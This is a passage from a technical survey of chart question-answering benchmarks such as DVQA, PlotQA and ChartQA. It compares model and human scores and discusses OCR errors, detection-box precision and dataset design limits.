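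That conclusion holds for PReFIL but not for DVQA in general, because SANDY scored 40 points lower with the same error-free text and dictionary. Better reading helped a great deal only once the network could measure and compare bars. Replacing Tesseract with oracle OCR raised PReFIL's score by 27 points and SANDY's by 11.

Measurement remained PReFIL's weakest skill even with oracle OCR, which gave it perfect text. In one test under this condition, the researchers had it rebuild each chart's data table by answering a series of questions, such as how many bars there were, what each was called and what its value was. PReFIL got 99.97% of the counts right and 97.78% of the labels, but only 84.75% of the values. It made mistakes when the legend covered part of a bar and when a question combined several measurements that differed only slightly.

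People had to read the labels themselves, so the fair comparison for their 88.18% is PReFIL's 80.04% with improved OCR, not 96.53%. People's errors were mostly on questions that required reading or combining values, which suggests that many came from careless estimates or arithmetic mistakes.

### PReFIL on FigureQA

PReFIL did not need a dictionary for FigureQA. It scored 92.79% on the questions that Microsoft's editorial team had answered, compared with the team's 91.21%.

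PReFIL did better than people on 12 of the 15 templates. Its lead was largest on medians, where it scored about 93%, more than six points above people. People tire when ranking many bars of similar height, while a network applies the same procedure to every chart. People did slightly better at identifying the smallest area under a curve, and they also did better on smoothness and roughness. PReFIL scored 71.87% on "Is X the smoothest?", about six points below people, even though it could learn the roughness formula from labelled examples.

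PReFIL's success on both benchmarks shows that a fairly simple network could learn to compare marks drawn by a particular program. It had trained on more than a million questions from the same generator that produced the test, while the people tested had only general experience with charts.

### Pointing and spelling after PReFIL

Later systems used better ways to refer to labels. *STL-CQA* (Singh and Shekhar, 2020) replaced each label in a question with its role and order, so that "USA" might become "xlabel 3". Because each axis and the legend have their own numbering, a missed label should affect only the numbering in its group. The network reached 97.51% on Test-Novel, but Singh and Shekhar tested it only with oracle OCR.

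The accuracy gap between real and perfect (oracle) OCR nearly closed in 2022. Masry and colleagues built VisionTaPas, which recovers the chart's data table and then answers from the table and the image together. With real OCR, it scored 94.54% on Test-Novel, less than a point below its score with oracle OCR and well above PReFIL's 80.04%. Masry and colleagues credit their approach with being more robust to OCR errors, but they also used different OCR software, so part of the gain may come from fewer errors.

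The results with the gold table, meaning the true data behind the chart, repeat the contrast seen four years earlier between SANDY and MOM. VisionTaPas can answer by selecting a cell of the table, much as SANDY selects an index. It scored 99.36% on familiar words and 99.37% on new ones. VL-T5, which writes its answer out as text, scored 98.90% on familiar words but 80.18% on new ones, even though the table it was given contained the correct word.

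General-purpose vision-language models do not automatically master DVQA either. *ChartQA-X* (Hegde, Fazli and Seifi, 2025) tested six small models on a random sample of DVQA questions, and their scores ranged from 43.89% to 89.67%. The scoring appears to have accepted any answer that contained the correct one, which is more lenient than DVQA's rule. Further training on explanations of other charts raised Qwen2-VL from 82.57% to 97.32% but lowered InternVL-2.5 from 76.91% to 72.57%.

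### Why the researchers asked for real charts

By 2019 PReFIL had outperformed people on FigureQA, and it seemed to need only better text reading to do the same on DVQA. Kafle and colleagues took this as a sign that the field needed harder benchmarks. Like FigureQA, DVQA draws all its charts with a single plotting library. *LEAF QA* (2020) also notes that none of DVQA's axis labels is longer than six characters, which makes them much simpler than the names of countries or government departments.

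The DVQA paper recommended using charts from real documents, where designers add notes, arrows and other text. These would probably break the local dictionary, because every extra piece of text can shift the numbering just as a missing one does. The paper also recommended questions written by people. On CLEVR, models trained only on generated questions had lost much of their accuracy when people asked questions in their own words. The paper also proposed drawing questions from whole documents, since the text around a chart often holds information needed to understand it.

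ChartQA later met the first two requests. When Masry and colleagues ran PReFIL on its questions, the model answered 4.8% correctly.

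## PlotQA: estimating values and calculating with them

All answers in DVQA are common words or numbers, or labels printed in the chart. Most answers in PlotQA, which Methani and Ganguly posted in 2019 and published in 2020, fall outside these categories. For example, one question asks for the ratio of the sodium content in two samples. The reference answer, 1.086, does not appear in the chart, so a model has to estimate two heights and divide one by the other.

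### Real numbers in drawn charts

Methani and Ganguly collected data from public sources such as the World Bank and the Global Terrorism Database. The data cover 841 variables, such as fertility rate, rainfall and coal production, for 160 entities, including countries, cities, films and foods. The values run from 0 to 3.5 quadrillion, whereas nearly all of DVQA's bars show one of ten values.

A program used these numbers to draw 224,377 charts, including vertical and horizontal bar charts, line charts and scatter plots. Each has 2 to 12 positions along one axis and up to four series in the legend. The program varied the fonts, gridlines, line styles, markers and legend positions, and chose from 73 colours. PlotQA's charts are as artificial as DVQA's, but their labels and values are real.

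To collect questions, the researchers showed 1,400 of the charts to five crowdworkers each, paid them 10 cents per question, and told them to ask complex questions that involved several elements of the chart. They condensed the 7,000 questions into 74 templates and filled these in for every chart, which produced 28,952,641 questions, or about 129 per chart.

Filling template slots with real variable names often produces nonsense. For a chart of the "race of students" in several cities, one template produced a question about cities where the race of the students was "greater than the average". Annotators rewrote such phrases by hand, changing this one to "the percentage of Asian students". The final questions therefore read more naturally than DVQA's, but each still follows one of 74 templates.

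### Three kinds of question, three kinds of answer

PlotQA groups its questions by what they test and by where the answer comes from. A fixed-vocabulary answer is on a list set before testing, while an open-vocabulary answer need not be on any list. The examples below, some shortened, are all about a chart of diesel prices. The percentages give each answer type's share of the questions in its column.

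| Answer | Structure | Data retrieval | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no | Does the graph contain grids? (37%) | Does the price in Barbados increase every year? (5%) | Is the gap between the 2002 and 2004 prices greater in Angola than in Lebanon? (2%) |
| Fixed vocabulary | How are the legend labels stacked? (63%) | What is the label of the X-axis? (19%) | In how many years is the price greater than 0.6 units? (16%) |
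| Open vocabulary | none | What was the price in Lebanon in 2008? (76%) | What is the ratio of Lebanon's price in 2010 to that in 2014? (82%) |

In PlotQA's test set, 80.76% of the questions have open-vocabulary answers, so a classifier that picks from a fixed list cannot score above about 19%, even if it extracts the chart's data perfectly.

Reasoning questions make up 82% of the test set, although only 37 of the 74 templates are reasoning templates. This is probably because many of these templates compare two years or two countries, and a chart contains many such pairs. A chart with 12 years on its axis has 66 pairs of years, which allows 66 questions per country about the difference between two years. The 82% share therefore probably reflects the number of pairs in each chart as well as what the crowdworkers wanted to know.

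### One bar through the pipeline

Methani and Ganguly doubted that a single network could find the marks, read their values, connect them to labels and calculate. They built a pipeline that recovers the chart's data table and then answers the question from the table. Sudova's bar for 2020 in the wheat chart would pass through it as follows:

1. A detection network called Faster R-CNN draws a box around every element of the chart and labels each box as a bar, a legend name, an axis label and so on. One box surrounds Sudova's bar.
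2. Tesseract reads the text inside the text boxes, including "2020", "Sudova", "20" and "30".
3. The pipeline assigns the bar to the nearest label on the horizontal axis, "2020".
4. It finds the main colour inside the bar's box, orange. The legend name closest to the orange patch is "Sudova", so the bar belongs to Sudova.
5. It takes the height of the box, finds the labelled values just below and above it, 20 and 30, and interpolates between them to get 25.
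6. It writes 25 in the table, in the row for 2020 and the column for Sudova.

Once the table is full, a question-answering program converts the question into many candidate formulas, ranks them and runs the highest-ranked one on the table. For "How much more wheat did Norland harvest than Sudova in 2020?", a correct formula would find the row for 2020 and subtract Sudova's value from Norland's. Because the program calculates its answer, it can produce a number that was not an answer in its training data.

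Simple questions such as "Does the graph contain grids?" do not need a table, so the full system uses a small network that takes the question and sends it either to the pipeline or to SAN, the classifier that had failed to read labels in DVQA. The network picked the better route for 87.3% of validation questions.

### An overlap that suits photographs

Researchers usually judge a detection network by overlap, the area shared by the predicted box and the true box divided by the total area they cover. The usual threshold is 0.5. This is reasonable for photographs, where a loose box around a dog still shows that there is a dog and roughly where it is.

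In a bar chart, the pipeline reads a bar's value from the edge of the box that the network draws around it, so a misplaced edge gives a wrong value. Methani and Ganguly show a bar with a true value of 680 whose predicted box has an overlap of 0.58 with the true box. This counts as a correct detection, but the pipeline reads the bar's value as 760, an error of 12%.

The geometry shows how little protection the threshold gives. Suppose a bar starts at zero and the predicted box has the right base and width but extends too high. If the box is taller than the bar by a fraction e, the overlap is:

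overlap = 1/(1 + e)

At an overlap of 0.5, the box can be twice as tall as the bar and give double the true value. An overlap of 0.75 allows a reading that is a third too high, and 0.9 allows one that is 11% too high. PlotQA accepts numeric answers within 5% of the true value, and guaranteeing that would require an overlap of about 0.95.

Overlap also penalises errors that don't affect the value, such as a box that is too wide but has its top in the right place. In the example, if the bar started at zero, an error in height alone would have left an overlap of 680/760, or 0.89, so the box must have been loose on other sides too.

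Ganguly, Methani and colleagues examined the problem further in *A Systematic Evaluation of Object Detection Networks for Scientific Plots* (2020). In their example, a chart of neonatal deaths, boxes with overlaps of 0.5 and 0.75 led to the wrong conclusion about which of two years had fewer deaths in Cuba, but boxes with an overlap of 0.9 led to the right one.

### From boxes to tables

Averaged over all element types, the PlotQA detector scored 96.43% at an overlap of 0.5 and 72.29% at 0.9. At 0.9, it scored 85.54% on bars but only 37.65% on lines and 18.07% on scatter-plot dots.

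To measure the effect on the tables, the researchers split each one into triples, such as (Poland, 1964, 10,000 tractors), and compared these with the triples in the gold table. The F1 score combines the share of extracted triples that are correct with the share of gold triples that the pipeline found, and is 1 only if both are perfect. PlotQA's pipeline scored 0.68.

Methani and Ganguly blame the loose boxes, but misread text probably contributed. After detection, the OCR program read 91.38% of the horizontal-axis labels and 91.99% of the legend names correctly. If a triple needs both names and the errors are independent, only about 84% of triples would have the correct names, not counting errors in the values. A misread label on the vertical axis also distorts the values interpolated from it.

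One of the paper's examples, a chart of user ratings for four mobile phone operators, contains both kinds of error. The edge of a box cut through a legend name, so "Indoor" became "Indoo". The extracted values compare with the true ones as follows:

| Operator | Indoor, true | Indoor, extracted | Outdoor, true | Outdoor, extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 3.55 | 3.53 | 3.45 | 3.45 |
| Airtel | 3.62 | 3.60 | 3.38 | 3.40 |
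| Vodafone | 3.73 | 4.0 | 3.51 | 3.35 |
| Reliance | 3.57 | 3.62 | 3.41 | 3.40 |

All four outdoor readings are within 5% of the true values, but Vodafone drops from the highest outdoor rating to the lowest. The difference between the highest and lowest ratings is 0.10 instead of 0.13, an error of 23%. A wrong reading can also lead to a correct answer. Vodafone's indoor reading is 7% too high and would count as wrong, but its outdoor reading is too low, so the errors partly cancel when the two are added. The total of 7.35 is close enough to the true 7.24 to count as correct.

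The question-answering program made mistakes of its own. It returned 3.35 when asked for the ratio of Airtel's indoor rating to Vodafone's outdoor rating, but 3.35 is Vodafone's outdoor rating in the extracted table. It returned 6.85, the sum of Reliance's and Idea's outdoor ratings, when asked whether that sum was more than the highest single rating. The correct answer was "yes".

Ganguly and colleagues tried to get tighter boxes with a new detector, PlotNet. It finds candidate regions by tracing edges, which suits the clean outlines of a drawn chart, and joins neighbouring pieces of text into one label. PlotNet scored 93.44% at an overlap of 0.9. With its boxes, the F1 score for tables rose to 0.77, up from 0.57 with the best earlier detector in the same study. The tables still had many wrong entries, partly because even an overlap of 0.9 is too loose for a 5% margin.

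### Scores for models and people

A network that saw only the chart scored 4.84% on PlotQA, and one that saw only the question scored 5.35%. SAN scored 7.76%, the pipeline alone 18.46% and the hybrid 22.52%. The existing models BAN and LoRRA each scored 0.02% or less. Methani and Ganguly point out that neither could produce open-vocabulary answers. That limits how high they could score, but it doesn't explain why they scored below a network that never saw the chart, so these two results probably reflect trouble in adapting the models to PlotQA.

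The hybrid did far better on DVQA, scoring 59.54% on charts with new words, compared with 45.81% for SANDY. DVQA's short labels and narrow range of values probably made its tables easier to extract.

In-house annotators answered 5,860 PlotQA questions about 160 test charts and got 80.47% right. The breakdown, in percentages, is:

| Question | Answer | People | SAN | Pipeline | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
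| Structure | yes/no | 99.77 | 91.12 | 0.00 | 91.12 |
| Structure | fixed | 99.29 | 66.85 | 42.12 | 66.86 |
| Data retrieval | yes/no | 100 | 97.32 | 0.00 | 97.32 |
| Data retrieval | fixed | 83.31 | 30.76 | 16.07 | 22.64 |
| Data retrieval | open | 87.58 | 0.00 | 57.39 | 57.39 |
| Reasoning | yes/no | 76.51 | 62.75 | 0.00 | 62.75 |
| Reasoning | fixed | 59.97 | 16.03 | 7.24 | 7.95 |
| Reasoning | open | 58.01 | 0.00 | 14.95 | 14.95 |

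The pipeline read single values correctly more than half the time, but its accuracy was 14.95% on questions that required calculating with them. The hybrid got nearly all the possible benefit of combining the two routes, except on fixed-vocabulary questions about data and reasoning. It scored lower than SAN alone on those because the network that chose between routes sent too many of them to the pipeline.

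People's overall score of 80.47% is hard to reconcile with their scores on each type of question. Reasoning questions with open answers make up about two-thirds of the test set, and people got only 58.01% of them right. Weighting the human scores by each question type's share of the test set gives an overall score of about 64%. The same calculation for the hybrid gives 22.7%, close to its reported 22.52%. The annotators' sample therefore probably contained far fewer reasoning questions than the full test set, and 64% is the better figure to compare with a model's overall score.

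### Exact answers from unlabelled marks

Methani and Ganguly attribute most human errors to the difficulty of reading values precisely enough, even with the 5% margin. People's success rate fell from 87.58% when they had to read one value to 58.01% when they had to calculate a number from several. As in the wheat chart, subtraction can magnify small reading errors.

Part of the difficulty comes from the charts. The program computes reference answers from the original data, which sometimes has six decimal places, but a chart without printed values shows those numbers only as positions. No one can read an exact answer such as "1.086" off such a chart. A wrong answer to such a question may therefore come from poor measurement or poor reasoning, and the score does not separate the two.

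A network can learn to estimate chart values more precisely than people do. In *MatCha*, Liu, Piccinno and colleagues (2022) trained a model to reconstruct the data table or plotting code from a chart image, and to solve arithmetic problems. Some of the tables came from PlotQA's training charts, and the model later trained on PlotQA's questions too. It scored 90.7% without being given the gold table on the larger of PlotQA's two question sets, which has about 29 million questions.

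Comparison results in *MatCha* show how much the need to read values from the chart limited other models. VL-T5, which generates its answers as text, scored 84.7% on the same questions with the gold table and 56.0% when it had to rely on text and values extracted from the image, a drop of nearly 29 points.

MatCha's result is well above the human score on either estimate. But like PReFIL on DVQA, the model was trained on charts and questions from the same generator as the test, so the result doesn't show how well it would read values from charts in another style.

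General-purpose models had more trouble. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced CRBench, a benchmark of 2,453 questions about charts without printed values. Each answer is a number that must be within 2% of the true value. People scored 78.64%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 55.32% and GPT-4o 21.69%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small open model, did better than both at 66.25%. Prompting for step-by-step reasoning barely changed the scores of Gemini and GPT-4o and lowered Qwen's to 60.74%. One might expect this if the main error is in judging positions.

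Zhang and colleagues conclude that most models rely on recognising printed text rather than on visual reasoning. The scores are consistent with this, but every chart in CRBench lacks printed values, so the benchmark does not show how the same models would do if the numbers were added. The 2% rule is also stricter than its justification suggests. The researchers chose it because human estimates "consistently" fell within that margin, yet people's answers fell outside it on about a fifth of the questions, and on 48% of those about real charts that combined bars with lines.

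### LEAF-QA and LEAF-QA++

LEAF-QA, also published in 2020, draws its charts from real tables as PlotQA does, but it leaves out questions that ask for exact values. According to *LEAF QA*, the numbers come from sources such as the World Bank, the US census and stock prices, though the researchers filled gaps in the tables with random numbers that matched the rest of the column. They used Matplotlib to draw about 250,000 charts, including pie charts, donut charts and box plots, which PlotQA lacks.

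The roughly two million questions come from some 35 templates modelled on GRE data questions. To vary the wording, the researchers used Google Translate to produce 3 to 10 paraphrases of each template. The answers are mostly labels from the chart, along with common words, small counts and chart types. Some questions, such as one asking for all the years in which growth was higher than in 2004, have several correct answers, but a model gets full marks for naming just one.

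LEAF-Net, the researchers' own model, finds the labels with a detection network and refers to them by role and order, as STL-CQA later did. It scored 67.42% with oracle OCR and 55.94% with real OCR. Most of the drop came from questions whose answer was a label, where the score fell from 60.77% to 42.89%. In one example the network picked the correct label, but the OCR program added a stray character that made the answer wrong. A network given only the question scored 18.85%.

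Singh and Shekhar extended LEAF-QA to LEAF-QA++ in the paper that introduced STL-CQA. They raised the number of templates to 75, wrote the paraphrases by hand, balanced the common answers and added questions that depend on values. One template is for questions about how many groups of bars have a highest value less than twice their lowest. A model has to compare sizes fairly precisely to answer these, but the answer is a small count rather than a decimal, so small errors in the estimated heights often don't change it.

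With oracle OCR, STL-CQA scored 92.22% on LEAF-QA++ charts from familiar data sources and 84.54% on charts from new ones. The drop was largest for data questions, from 91.38% to 78.67%. Singh and Shekhar note that a single program draws all the charts in their benchmark and that templates cannot capture the full range of questions people ask. PlotQA shares both weaknesses to some degree. They considered human-written questions hard to collect because the writers would need to understand the charts well enough to ask reasonable but difficult questions.

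## ChartQA: published charts and questions written by people

FigureQA, DVQA and PlotQA use only charts drawn by plotting programs, with questions generated from templates. ChartQA (2022) uses charts that organisations had published for human readers, and people wrote 9,608 of its questions. Singh and Shekhar had thought that human-written questions would be hard to collect, but a small study in 2020 had shown that crowdworkers could write them.

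### What people ask without a template

For *Answering Questions about Charts and Generating Visual Explanations* (2020), Kim, Hoque and Agrawala used 47 bar charts and five line charts. Some came from Pew Research Center reports and other web pages, and the researchers made others from existing tables. Each crowdworker wrote five questions about one chart, answered ten questions, and explained how they had found the answers. The researchers removed questions that could not be answered from the chart, leaving 629.

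About 70% of the questions were compositional. Of these, 38% asked about the highest or lowest value, 22% about the difference between two values and 7% about a sum. Another 12% combined several such operations, such as finding the gap between the highest and lowest values. Only 12% of all the questions were visual, meaning they referred to the look of the chart, but 51% of the explanations did so, which shows that people often described finding the answer by eye even when they had asked about the data.

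The researchers also built a system to answer the questions. One chart showed, for each of several religions, the share of chaplains who thought extremism was common (orange) or not common (blue). A visual question about it was "Which religion has the longest orange component?" Sempre, the program that answered questions from tables in PlotQA's pipeline, could not handle this alone, because the table has no column for "orange". Kim and colleagues therefore had their system translate the question into terms of the data:

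1. "Component" is on a list of words for bars and their parts, so the system takes it to mean a segment of a bar.
2. "Orange" is a colour. The system compares a standard orange with the two colours in the chart and picks the closer one, which stands for the response "common".
3. "Longest" asks for the greatest length, and length stands for a percentage.

The rewritten question asks which religion has the highest percentage of "common" responses, and Sempre answers "Muslims".

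The full system answered 51% of the questions correctly, compared with 39% for Sempre alone. On visual questions, it led by 53 percentage points. At least one correct answer came from a wrong method. When asked how often Brazil and Russia had swapped places in a GDP ranking, the system counted the lines for the two countries, which happened to give the right number. Its input was a file describing a chart's data and encodings rather than an image, and for charts that existed only as pictures, the researchers had to add the encodings by hand.

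### Charts from four publishers

Masry and colleagues collected ChartQA's charts from four websites. Statista covers business, politics and many other topics. Pew publishes research on public opinion and social trends. Our World in Data covers global issues such as health and poverty, and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) publishes data for policymakers.

For three of the sites, the researchers could also download the data tables and files that record the position of every bar and label, but Pew's charts were available only as images. In his master's thesis, *Chart Question Answering with Visual and Logical Reasoning*, Masry (2022) adds that the team marked up 825 Pew charts by hand to train its data-extraction software.

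The number of charts from each source is as follows:

| Source | Questions | Bar | Line | Pie | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statista | human | 1,696 | 401 | 387 | 2,484 |
| Pew | human | 783 | 249 | 271 | 1,303 |
| Our World in Data | human | 507 | 279 | 0 | 786 |
| OECD | human | 128 | 103 | 0 | 231 |
| Statista | generated | 15,223 | 1,768 | 150 | 17,141 |

The benchmark has 20,882 charts in total, about a thousand fewer than the table adds up to, so some charts apparently have questions of both kinds. Bar charts make up 65% of the charts with human questions and 89% of those with generated ones, while pie charts make up 14% of the first group and less than 1% of the second.

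### Questions from crowdworkers

Each crowdworker wrote two questions about a chart, with answers, and answered two questions that other workers had written. The two workers' answers did not match exactly for 39% of the questions, and the researchers chose the final answers to those. Workers could see the chart's values as printed labels, so they could calculate with exact numbers, whereas PlotQA's annotators had to estimate values from the axis.

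The instructions asked for two kinds of question. Compositional questions had to involve at least two operations, such as a sum and a comparison. Visual questions had to refer to the appearance of the marks. Masry and colleagues sorted a random sample of 300 human-written questions into four types:

| Type | Example | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compositional | How many years does the poverty percentage rose above 11%? | 43.0 |
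| Compositional and visual | Which opinion differs most between the second and third age groups from the left? (shortened) | 33.3 |
| Data retrieval | What share of men find Valentine's Day overrated? (reworded) | 13.0 |
| Visual | What value does the light blue bar furthest to the right show? (reworded) | 10.7 |

Grammatical slips like the one in the first example are part of the test, because a model has to handle questions as people type them. The human-written questions use 6,150 different words or other tokens, compared with 85 different words in FigureQA's questions.

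Masry and colleagues write that the large share of compositional questions reflects the complex questions people really ask. This is hard to judge because the team asked annotators to write such questions. The earlier study is a better guide to what people choose to ask. Its share of compositional questions is similar (70%, against 76% in ChartQA), but its share of visual questions is much smaller (12%, against 44%). Visual references are therefore probably much more common in ChartQA than in the questions people ordinarily ask.

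Of the 132 visual questions in the sample, 45% referred to colour, as in "orange line", and 40% to length, as in "tallest bar". The tallest bar usually has the largest value, which a model can find in the data table, but the table does not record which line is orange.

### Which year had the most divergent opinions?

One of ChartQA's sample questions is "Which year has the most divergent opinions about Brazil's economy?" The chart has two lines, and the reference answer is 2015. The figures below, from Pew Research Center's *Topline Results* (2015), fit the question and give the percentages of Brazilians who described their country's economic situation as good and as bad.

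| Year | Good | Bad | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 62 | 36 | 26 |
| 2011 | 54 | 45 | 9 |
| 2012 | 65 | 35 | 30 |
| 2013 | 59 | 41 | 18 |
| 2014 | 32 | 67 | 35 |
| 2015 | 13 | 87 | 74 |

The question does not mention lines, subtraction or a maximum, so the reader has to work out that "divergent" refers to the distance between the lines. The reader can then find the gap between the two values for each of the six years and report the year with the largest one. Someone looking at the chart can skip the arithmetic, because the lines are furthest apart at the right-hand end.

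The gap in 2015 is more than twice as large as any other, so a model could misread several values badly and still answer correctly. It could also get the right answer by the wrong method, such as picking the year with the highest value, the year with the lowest value, or the last year shown, because all three are 2015.

In ordinary English, opinions diverge most when people disagree most, so 2011 is also a sensible answer. That year, 54% of Brazilians said good and 45% said bad, whereas in 2015 they largely agreed that things were bad. Zainulbhai's 2015 Pew article, *Brazil's corruption scandal, economy drive Rousseff's ratings to record low*, treats the change as a steep fall in confidence. The crowdworker was describing the shape of the chart, so a model that answered based on how much Brazilians disagreed would be marked wrong.

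To answer a second sample question about the chart, a model must find the peak value of the orange line. The answer is 87, so the orange line stands for "bad". This question needs no arithmetic, but a model that has only the table cannot tell which column to search.

### Questions generated from summaries

Writing questions by hand is expensive, so Masry and colleagues generated another 23,111 from the short summaries that Statista publishes with its charts. They used T5, a language model that turns one text into another, after training it on SQuAD, a collection of questions about written passages. One copy of T5 picked phrases from a summary as possible answers, and another wrote a question for each.

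One summary, for example, gave Portugal's population in 2020 as about 10.29 million. Neither copy received the chart as input. The first picked out "2020", and the second wrote "In what year did Portugal's population reach 10.29 million?"

Some of the questions could not be answered from the chart, such as one asking which province includes Cape Town. The researchers therefore discarded every question whose answer did not appear in the chart's data table. They then checked 1,250 of the remaining questions, found that 86.64% were complete, answerable and correct, and removed the faulty ones from the test set. If the same error rate holds in the training set, about 2,800 of its 20,901 generated questions are faulty.

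The filter also limits what the generated questions can test. If a summary mentions a 12-point rise in a rate, the number 12 is usually not in the table, so the filter discards a question with that answer. Most of the remaining questions only require looking something up. A few need a comparison, such as one about the second leading cause of death among state prisoners, but even then the answer is a label in the table. Masry describes this half as mostly data retrieval without visual references, and *Chart-based Reasoning* (2024) calls it "more simplistic in nature" than the human-written half.

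### VisionTaPas

VisionTaPas, which had come close on DVQA to the score it got when given error-free text, also did best in the original ChartQA tests. It recovers a chart's data table with an extended version of ChartOCR, a program that finds key points such as the corners of bars and the bends in lines. The software then works much like PlotQA's pipeline, and for a pie chart it measures the angle of each slice.

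The extracted values scored 83.85% on ChartQA's test charts. This score measures how close the values are to the true ones, not the share that are exactly right, and it does not account for misread labels.

VisionTaPas extends TaPas, a model that answers questions about tables by selecting cells and choosing an operation, such as a sum, a count or an average, to apply to them. VisionTaPas adds a network that divides the chart image into patches, and a component that combines information from the patches with the question and the table. In principle, the model can then connect the word "orange" with an orange bar and the bar with its cell in the table.

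Masry and colleagues also added two operations that TaPas lacked, difference and ratio. For "How much more wheat did Norland harvest than Sudova in 2020?", the model should select the cells containing 30 and 25, choose "difference" and return 5.

The training data gave only the final answers, not the cells used to compute them, so the researchers had a program look for pairs of values that produced the right result. In the wheat table, three pairs differ by 5 (30 and 25, 25 and 20, and 45 and 40), but only the first answers the question. In a check of 100 such training examples, the program's guess was wrong for 24.

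The model applies a single operation to the cells it selects. It cannot add two numbers and subtract the result from a third, or calculate six gaps and compare them. It can still answer the question about Brazil by selecting the cell that contains "2015", but it would have to find that cell without calculating the gaps.

### Two tests behind one score

ChartQA's test set has 1,250 human-written and 1,250 generated questions. As in PlotQA, a numeric answer may be off by 5%, while any other answer has to match exactly. When the models had to work from extracted tables, their scores were:

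| Model | Sees the image | Human (%) | Generated (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TaPas | no | 28.72 | 53.84 | 41.28 |
| VisionTaPas | yes | 29.60 | 61.44 | 45.52 |
| T5 | no | 25.12 | 56.96 | 41.04 |
| VL-T5 | yes | 26.24 | 56.88 | 41.56 |

VisionTaPas correctly answered 370 of the 1,250 human-written test questions and 768 of the 1,250 generated ones. Its overall score of 45.52% averages these very different results, so it doesn't reflect performance on either type of question. Human-written questions make up only 29% of the whole benchmark, and the same model would have scored about 52% if the test set had kept that proportion.

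An average can also hide a change in what a model is good at. In Masry's thesis, a later model that worked from the true tables gained 11 points on the human-written questions and lost more than 5 on the generated ones, but its overall score rose by less than 3.

The chart image helped little on the human-written questions. VL-T5, which takes the image as input, scored only about one point higher than T5, which does not. VisionTaPas beat TaPas by a similar margin, and even that gain seems to have come from arithmetic. Without the difference and ratio operations, VisionTaPas scored 24.84%, nearly four points below TaPas. Masry and colleagues suggest that many visual questions refer to several parts of the chart at once, and that VL-T5 cannot follow such references.

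They also sorted 200 of the human-written test questions by type:

| Type | VisionTaPas (%) | VL-T5 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Data retrieval | 60.00 | 50.00 |
| Compositional | 34.88 | 24.41 |
| Compositional and visual | 29.78 | 19.14 |
| Visual | 16.21 | 21.62 |

VisionTaPas did worst on questions that only required finding a mark by its appearance, which suggests it used the picture poorly. But the samples are small. The percentages fit groups of 30, 86, 47 and 37 questions, so VisionTaPas answered 6 of the purely visual questions correctly and VL-T5 answered 8.

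VisionTaPas scored 49.80% on bar charts, 38.20% on line charts and 24.41% on pie charts. Masry and colleagues attribute the gap to data extraction, especially for pie charts, which are rare in the training data. Part of the gap probably also comes from the questions. The generated questions are easier, and nearly all the charts that have them are bar charts, so the pie-chart score comes mainly from harder questions.

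Older approaches did worse overall. PReFIL scored only 4.8% because it could only choose from a fixed list of answers. The PlotQA pipeline's question-answering program scored 38.00% when Masry and colleagues gave it tables they had extracted themselves.

### From drawn charts to published ones

Researchers had tested models on real charts before ChartQA. In 2018, Kafle and colleagues wrote over 500 structure questions about bar charts from the web and used them to test networks trained only on DVQA's synthetic charts. The SAN-based networks scored 59%, 15 points higher than the network that saw only the question.

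The researchers took this as a sign that what the networks had learned carried over to real charts, but much of it did not. On structure questions about DVQA's own charts, which were DVQA's easiest questions, the same networks had scored about 95%, roughly 50 points above the network that wasn't given the image.

As a harder test, Masry and colleagues trained VisionTaPas and VL-T5 on PlotQA alone and then tested them on ChartQA. In a second experiment, they trained the models on PlotQA and then on ChartQA.

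| Model | Training | Human (%) | Generated (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionTaPas | ChartQA | 29.60 | 61.44 | 45.52 |
| VisionTaPas | PlotQA | 25.12 | 38.80 | 31.96 |
| VisionTaPas | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 32.56 | 61.60 | 47.08 |
| VL-T5 | ChartQA | 26.24 | 56.88 | 41.56 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA | 22.08 | 19.84 | 20.96 |
| VL-T5 | PlotQA, then ChartQA | 40.08 | 63.60 | 51.84 |

Training on PlotQA instead of ChartQA lowered VisionTaPas's score by 14 points and VL-T5's by 21. Masry and colleagues conclude that ChartQA has harder visual and compositional questions and more varied language than earlier benchmarks. The breakdown by question type supports the claim about language better than the claim about reasoning. On the human-written questions, which involve most of the reasoning, each model lost only four or five points. On the generated questions, which mostly require looking something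 up, VisionTaPas lost 23 points and VL-T5 lost 37. Scores on the human-written questions were already low, so they had less room to fall.

VL-T5 may have lost more because it has to write out its answer instead of selecting a cell, which also hurt it on DVQA's new words.

Training on PlotQA first helped much more. It raised VL-T5's accuracy from 41.56% to 51.84%, with a gain of nearly 14 points on the human-written questions. Masry and colleagues found that the gains came mainly on compositional questions that did not require nested operations, such as dividing the sum of two numbers. PlotQA has millions of questions about differences, ratios and averages, so its 74 templates could teach VL-T5 arithmetic that ChartQA's 7,398 human-written training questions were too few to teach. VisionTaPas gained less than two points, which Masry and colleagues suggest is because it cannot carry out nested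 operations, even with more training.

A later experiment had a different result. *SBS Figures* (2024) reports that pretraining a model called Donut on earlier synthetic benchmarks with only template questions did not improve its ChartQA score, though pretraining it on the researchers' own synthetic charts did. Donut works directly from the image, whereas VL-T5 received an extracted table, so PlotQA may have taught VL-T5 more about calculating with a table than about reading a chart. The experiments also differ in other ways, including the amount of training, so they don't settle the question.

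Researchers still train models on program-generated charts and test them on published ones, because a program can produce any number of charts with known data. For example, *Effective Training Data Synthesis for Improving MLLM Chart Understanding* (2025) describes tuning vision-language models on synthetic charts and testing them on six benchmarks, including ChartQA.

### Three chart types and four house styles

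ChartQA's charts are real but not very varied. They include only bar, line and pie charts, with no scatter plots, maps or box plots. Hutchinson, Jianu and colleagues (2025) add in *Chart Question Answering from Real-World Analytical Narratives* that each question refers to a single chart, whereas analysts often compare several.

The small number of publishers is a more serious limitation, because each one tends to reuse its own fonts, colours and layout. Masry and colleagues divided the charts at random, so the same four publishers supply both the training and the test charts. A model can learn where Statista puts its labels and rely on this in the test. DVQA had a separate test set with new words, but ChartQA has no test set with charts from a new publisher.

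*EvoChart* (2024) reports that models' performance fell by more than 40% on a modified version of ChartQA, even for questions about charts from the training set. This suggests that the models had learned the particular charts or their style better than they had learned to read charts in general. The researchers also built a benchmark with 650 charts from 140 websites.

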